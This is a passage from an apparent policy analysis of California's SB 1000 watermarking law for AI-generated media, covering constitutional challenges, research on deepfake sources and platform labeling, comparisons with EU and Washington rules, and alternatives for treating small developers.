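The state's best reply is that the marks contain only facts, such as a name, a version and a time. The Ninth Circuit has objected to laws that required companies to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, but in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it upheld a required notice in phone shops about radiation guidelines. A hidden mark also does not change the picture's message. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content, partly because the label it required would have filled the whole screen of a satirical video. SB 1000 avoided much of this problem by dropping visible labels.

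Preventing deception is also closer to the original purpose of the *Zauderer* test than anything in AB 2013, although the people who might deceive viewers are usually the generator's users, not its developer. The Act would probably survive a challenge from a commercial company like Delta. An unpaid hobbyist would have a better chance, and a court could exempt that hobbyist without striking down the whole law.

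### Developers outside California

The Constitution also limits how far one state can regulate business in others. xAI argued that Colorado's old AI law exceeded that limit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, but the state replaced the law before the court decided.

The same argument could be made about the wording of California's Act. Once Californians can open the Seoul developer's site, the duty covers "any" image the system makes, including one that a customer in Busan makes for a friend in Busan. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that required royalties on art sold entirely outside the state.

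California would rely on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. The Court refused to strike down a state law just because it affects business elsewhere. That case involved pork sold in California, so it doesn't fully answer the point about Busan. A court could avoid the problem by reading the Act to cover only pictures with some connection to California, since California courts presume that state laws don't govern conduct outside the state.

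A California court also needs jurisdiction over the developer. In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that California courts had no jurisdiction over a Texas resident who had helped post software for unlocking DVDs, because posting it on a website didn't show that he had targeted California. A foreign hobbyist who posts model weights could make the same argument, but a company that does business with Californians would find it harder. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let a Californian sue a Canadian payments company in California for collecting data from his phone, even though the company hadn't singled out the state.

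Even if California won its case against the Seoul developer, it might struggle to collect, because courts generally refuse to enforce penalties owed to foreign governments. Collecting would be easier if an American app store or payment company held the developer's earnings.

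## Does covering small developers do enough good to justify the burden?

Covering small companies that run public image, video or voice generators probably does enough good to justify the burden, provided that platforms read the marks these generators put in their output. Covering hobbyists who only publish model weights is harder to justify, because anyone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can remove its marks.

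Supporters of wider coverage can argue that small apps and modified open-weight models produce a lot of harmful media, and that the old threshold exempted most of their makers. They can also argue that if only large companies mark their output, people may start to trust any unmarked picture.

### Where harmful media comes from

The clearest evidence concerns fake sexual images of real people. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from a 4chan board where people request such images. Over 41 days in early 2026, they found 24,105 fake images and videos. About 56% showed non-celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies.

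The researchers used a commercial classifier, which attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family of models and 67% of the videos to Wan. Anyone can download these models. The classifier may have made mistakes, and the researchers didn't use it to trace real photographs in which AI had only removed the clothes.

These figures support covering open-weight models more than they support removing the threshold. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that two versions of Stable Diffusion had a combined 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. The old threshold arguably covered such models already, and SB 1000 mainly extends coverage to the people who modify them.

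Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 people had uploaded 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" to Civitai, a model-sharing site. The tag nearly always meant that the model made realistic pictures of a particular person. About half of the uploaders had posted only one such model, though one person had posted 975. By December 2024, users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. The researchers also looked more closely at about 2,000 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, and found that 96% depicted women.

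However, 80% of the Civitai models were adapters, which the Act probably doesn't cover. If courts confirm that reading, the wider rule would cover at most about 6,900 of the 34,439 models. The rule also doesn't cover people who make fake nudes at home with someone else's model, because they haven't published a system.

Commercial "nudify" apps are easier to reach because their operators offer them to the public. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found links to 54 of them in 78,308 Reddit posts and comments from June to November 2025. Some nudify apps charge as little as six cents per image. The Act now covers any that run their own modified models, regardless of how many users they have.

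Large companies' systems can also cause this harm. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The old threshold didn't exempt a system that popular.

Marks also probably help less against fake nudes than against hoaxes and scams, which work only if people believe them. A mark can help a victim prove that a picture is fake, but it doesn't undo the humiliation, and the classmates who share the picture may already know it's fake.

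There is less evidence about which generators produce hoaxes. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and judged that 141 were AI-generated or 3D-rendered. Fourteen of these had Google's Gemini logo in the corner, so one large company's generator accounted for about a tenth, and possibly more, since the researchers didn't trace the rest.

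### How many generators mark their output

The most useful survey is from 2025, before California or the EU required marks. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators and found machine-readable marks in 19:

| Type of generator | Tested | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| A company's app with its own model | 10 | 8 |
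| An app that uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| A model or demo on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| An app that uses others' models under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

Companies with their own models marked images more often (80%) than everyone else (28%). This comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of company size. The group that uses models through an API includes Microsoft and Canva, and the researchers chose generators for their popularity, so some of the apps that didn't mark images may have had a million users.

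SB 1000 won't reach all of the 31 generators without marks. Nine were apps that used another company's model through an API, and their makers probably aren't covered providers. Twelve more were own-brand apps, whose makers are probably covered only if they modified the model or run it themselves. Many providers are also far from California. The survey lists a US provider for only 5 of the 30 apps in these two groups.

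### Whether platforms show the marks

A hidden mark helps most viewers only if a platform detects it and displays a label. Nine platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest, say they look for marks that generators attach, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

In their audit of the four social networks, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well this works. On September 21, 2026, they made 59 uploads of pictures and videos from ten popular generators. After 24 hours, the platforms had labeled 36 of the uploads (61%). Instagram labeled 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59% and X 41%. Earlier in the year, Indicator had found lower rates of about 50% for YouTube, a third for TikTok and 14% for Instagram, although it tested different generators.

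Platforms seem more likely to label content marked with the Content Credentials standard. The audit's results, added up by generator, show that platforms labeled 28 of 38 uploads (74%) that had Content Credentials when they left the generator, but only 8 of 21 (38%) that did not. The sample is small and the generators differ in other ways, but the result suggests that small developers' work on marking does much more good if they follow the standard than if they invent their own marks.

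Platforms still lose a lot of information. When the researchers downloaded the files they had uploaded, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could read. Some labels were also easy to miss. In a larger sample of posts, 40% of Instagram's AI labels appeared only in the post's description.

The results were worse for the posts that matter most. The researchers searched for topics such as floods, war and Donald Trump and found 43 realistic fakes among 400 posts, of which platforms had labeled only 14 (33%). The audit doesn't show how many of the other 29 had a mark when uploaded, so either the generators or the platforms could be at fault.

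### How much the wider rule could add

Suppose newly covered developers make a fifth of the AI pictures on social media, and the wider rule raises the share of their pictures that carry marks from 28% to 60%. If platforms label 61% of marked pictures, the rule adds labels to about 20% of these developers' pictures, or 4% of all AI pictures on social media. If platforms label 90% of marked pictures, the gain is nearly 6%. The fifth and the 60% are guesses, but any realistic figures would probably give a modest gain.

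A modest gain could still be worthwhile, but labels also affect what people trust. Studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues reviewed found that labels can help people recognize AI content but can also make them more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. This supports the argument that partial marking is risky. But marking will still be incomplete under SB 1000, so the remaining unlabeled fakes may become more convincing.

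Suppose there are 100 fake pictures, 40 of them labeled, and people believe half of the 60 unlabeled ones, or 30 fakes. If wider coverage raises the number of labeled pictures to 60, people would have to believe more than 75% of the 40 unlabeled ones for the total to exceed 30. An increase that large seems unlikely, so wider coverage probably helps overall. This example assumes that nobody believes a labeled fake, which is too optimistic, since some of the studies found that labels don't remove all the harm.

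### Objections to covering small developers

One objection is that people who make abusive tools are the least likely to comply. Medeiros and colleagues found that many people in the forums they studied knew about the relevant laws but weren't worried about them. Removing models from well-known websites also has limited effect. The people Cui and colleagues studied shared nearly all of their sexual models through a single archive site, and 63% of the models on that site had been deleted from their original host at least once.

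This objection is convincing when the developer wants to help people do harm. Prosecutors already have more direct laws to use against nudify sites, and hosting websites and app stores can intervene without the Act. Medeiros and colleagues cite Civitai's policy on real people's likenesses as evidence that hosts can act effectively. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that app stores removed dozens of nudify apps after press coverage.

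The objection is much weaker when the developer is honest and only the user wants to deceive. A scammer who signs up for a small voice-cloning service would prefer an unmarked recording, but the service marks it anyway. Determined scammers may remove the mark or use another service, but many other people won't bother. In the audit of social networks, 31 of the 141 generated posts still had a visible AI mark, such as a logo in the corner that could easily be cropped out.

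The cost to honest developers is a more serious problem. If 300 to 750 startups each spend what Delta Pictures would, their first-year costs will total about $5 million to $70 million. A single large fraud can cost that much. The Hong Kong company lost $25.6 million to a fake video call, but marks probably wouldn't have prevented it, because the employee was on a live call and the Act doesn't require video-call services to check for marks.

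Model developers could take on some of the burden. In the 2025 survey, almost all the models that the smaller apps said they used came from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore argued that the main models' developers should build in robust marks instead of leaving the work to small app makers. This would help many apps at once, but fine-tuning can weaken such marks, and a covered provider still has to add its own name.

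The third objection is that marks are useless if platforms ignore them. The September audit shows that this is only partly true, and California's rules for large platforms should help from January 1, 2027. But those rules don't cover ordinary phone calls. A grandparent who gets a call from a cloned voice sees no label, even if the startup that made the voice marked it perfectly. The mark might help investigators later if someone kept the original file.

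### How the EU and Washington treat small developers

The EU covers developers of every size but gives small ones some concessions, whereas Washington exempts them.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, and the cap for small and medium-sized firms is whichever amount is lower. Delta, with annual revenue of $115,200, could owe at most about $3,500, less than California's penalty for a single day.

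Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should also consider cost and proportionality when they apply the marking rules, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. An app maker can rely on marks that a model's developer built in, as long as it can show that the marks work.

The EU's code of practice on marking is voluntary, and another law firm, PLMJ, notes that it lets small firms keep simpler compliance records. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, and about half were small and new companies, according to the European Commission. Not signing can mean more work. Delbianco and colleagues explain that non-signatories have to justify their own methods, may have to compare them with the code point by point, and may get more requests for information from regulators.

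The code may also help with the shortage of shared checking tools. It requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. According to the law firm Freshfields, one way to comply is for a group of signatories to run a common detector that is open to small firms. If someone builds that detector, small developers in California might be able to use it too.

Open source systems get no exemption from Article 50, as the law firm William Fry points out. But the article applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, and not to models on their own. A developer who posts only a file of weights has probably published a model rather than a system, so the EU encourages marking but doesn't require it. In California, the same upload probably makes the developer a covered provider.

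Washington's law is much easier on small developers. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), which takes effect on February 1, 2027, applies only to systems that consumers can use for personal purposes and that have more than 1,000,000 monthly users. It exempts sales to businesses and requires marks only as far as "commercially and technically reasonable". Developers can satisfy its rule on making marks hard to remove by using a common standard such as C2PA. The enacted version requires neither a checking tool nor a visible label, although the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy had described the bill as including one.

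| Rule | California | EU | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | None | None | Over 1,000,000 monthly users |
| Does cost limit the duty? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights posted alone | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Not covered below the threshold |
| Sales to businesses | No exemption | Narrow exceptions | Exempt |
| Extra time for existing systems | None | Four months | None |

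Washington's threshold has the same basic weakness as California's old one, since it doesn't specify how to count users of downloaded models. But Washington's legislators saw many of the same problems in 2026 and still chose to exempt small developers.

### Four alternatives for California

Legislators could bring back the threshold at a lower level, such as 100,000 monthly users. Delta and nearly all hobbyists would be exempt, while companies above the threshold could spread the cost over more users. But this would revive the disputes about how to count users, and more developers would be close enough to the threshold for the count to matter. It would also exempt people who delete the marking code from a popular model and share the result with a few thousand others. Legislators could fix that with a separate rule that forbids anyone to publish a model with its marking code removed.

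A revenue threshold would be easier to check. A limit of $1 million a year would exempt Delta, which could use its accounts to prove that it qualified. But the limit would also exempt a free model with millions of downloads, so it would work poorly for the open-weight models that worried the Senate committee's staff.

The Legislature could phase in the requirements by giving developers below the old threshold until September 30, 2027 to comply. This would let them wait for shared tools and for C2PA's queue to shorten. The public would lose fairly little at first, because California's rules for platforms don't begin until January and many platforms still fail to detect marks. Abusive services would get the extra time too, unless legislators excluded them.

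A phase-in would have been most useful in SB 1000 itself. An amendment passed in mid-2027 would come after careful developers had paid to comply. To help the others, it would have to cancel penalties for the months before it passed, which would reward some companies for ignoring the law.

**A right to cure** would give developers 30 days to fix a violation after a prosecutor notifies them. It would protect a developer from a penalty larger than its yearly revenue if it had never heard of SB 1000 or its marks had stopped working after a software update. It would not require new technology or a way to count users.

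The drawback is that some developers would do nothing until they got a warning letter. Lawsuits against small developers are already unlikely, so with a guaranteed second chance, they could ignore the Act with almost no risk of a penalty. A narrower version would apply only once per developer, only below the old threshold, and not to anyone who had deliberately removed marks. It could also require the developer to show that it had tried to comply. This version would still remove most of the risk of a ruinous penalty for an honest mistake, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of building the marks.

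California could require marks from whoever runs a public generator and exempt people who only publish weights. This is close to the EU's distinction between systems and models, and to Slater's argument about knowledge and control. Delta would have the same duties as now. The hobbyist with the watercolor model would have to add marks only if they ran the model on a public website themselves. If someone else ran it on one, that operator would have to add them.

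Whoever runs the server can sign each picture, record the time and repair the marking code, but a hobbyist can't do any of this for copies on strangers' computers. The change could also close a gap if it covered every public service, including those that use another company's model, since such apps made up 21 of the 31 generators without marks in the 2025 survey. The card app's owners would then have to preserve the marks they receive, which might cost $1,000 to $2,000.

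The main loss would be marks on pictures that people make at home. Some open-weight models would come without a built-in mark, which many users would have left in place. The rule for hosting websites would also lose most of its purpose unless legislators rewrote it. One compromise would be to keep a lighter duty for large developers of open-weight models to build in the best available mark, and to forbid others to remove it on purpose. Hobbyists who fine-tune those models would have to leave the marking code in place, but they wouldn't need a checking tool, a certificate or a watermark of their own.
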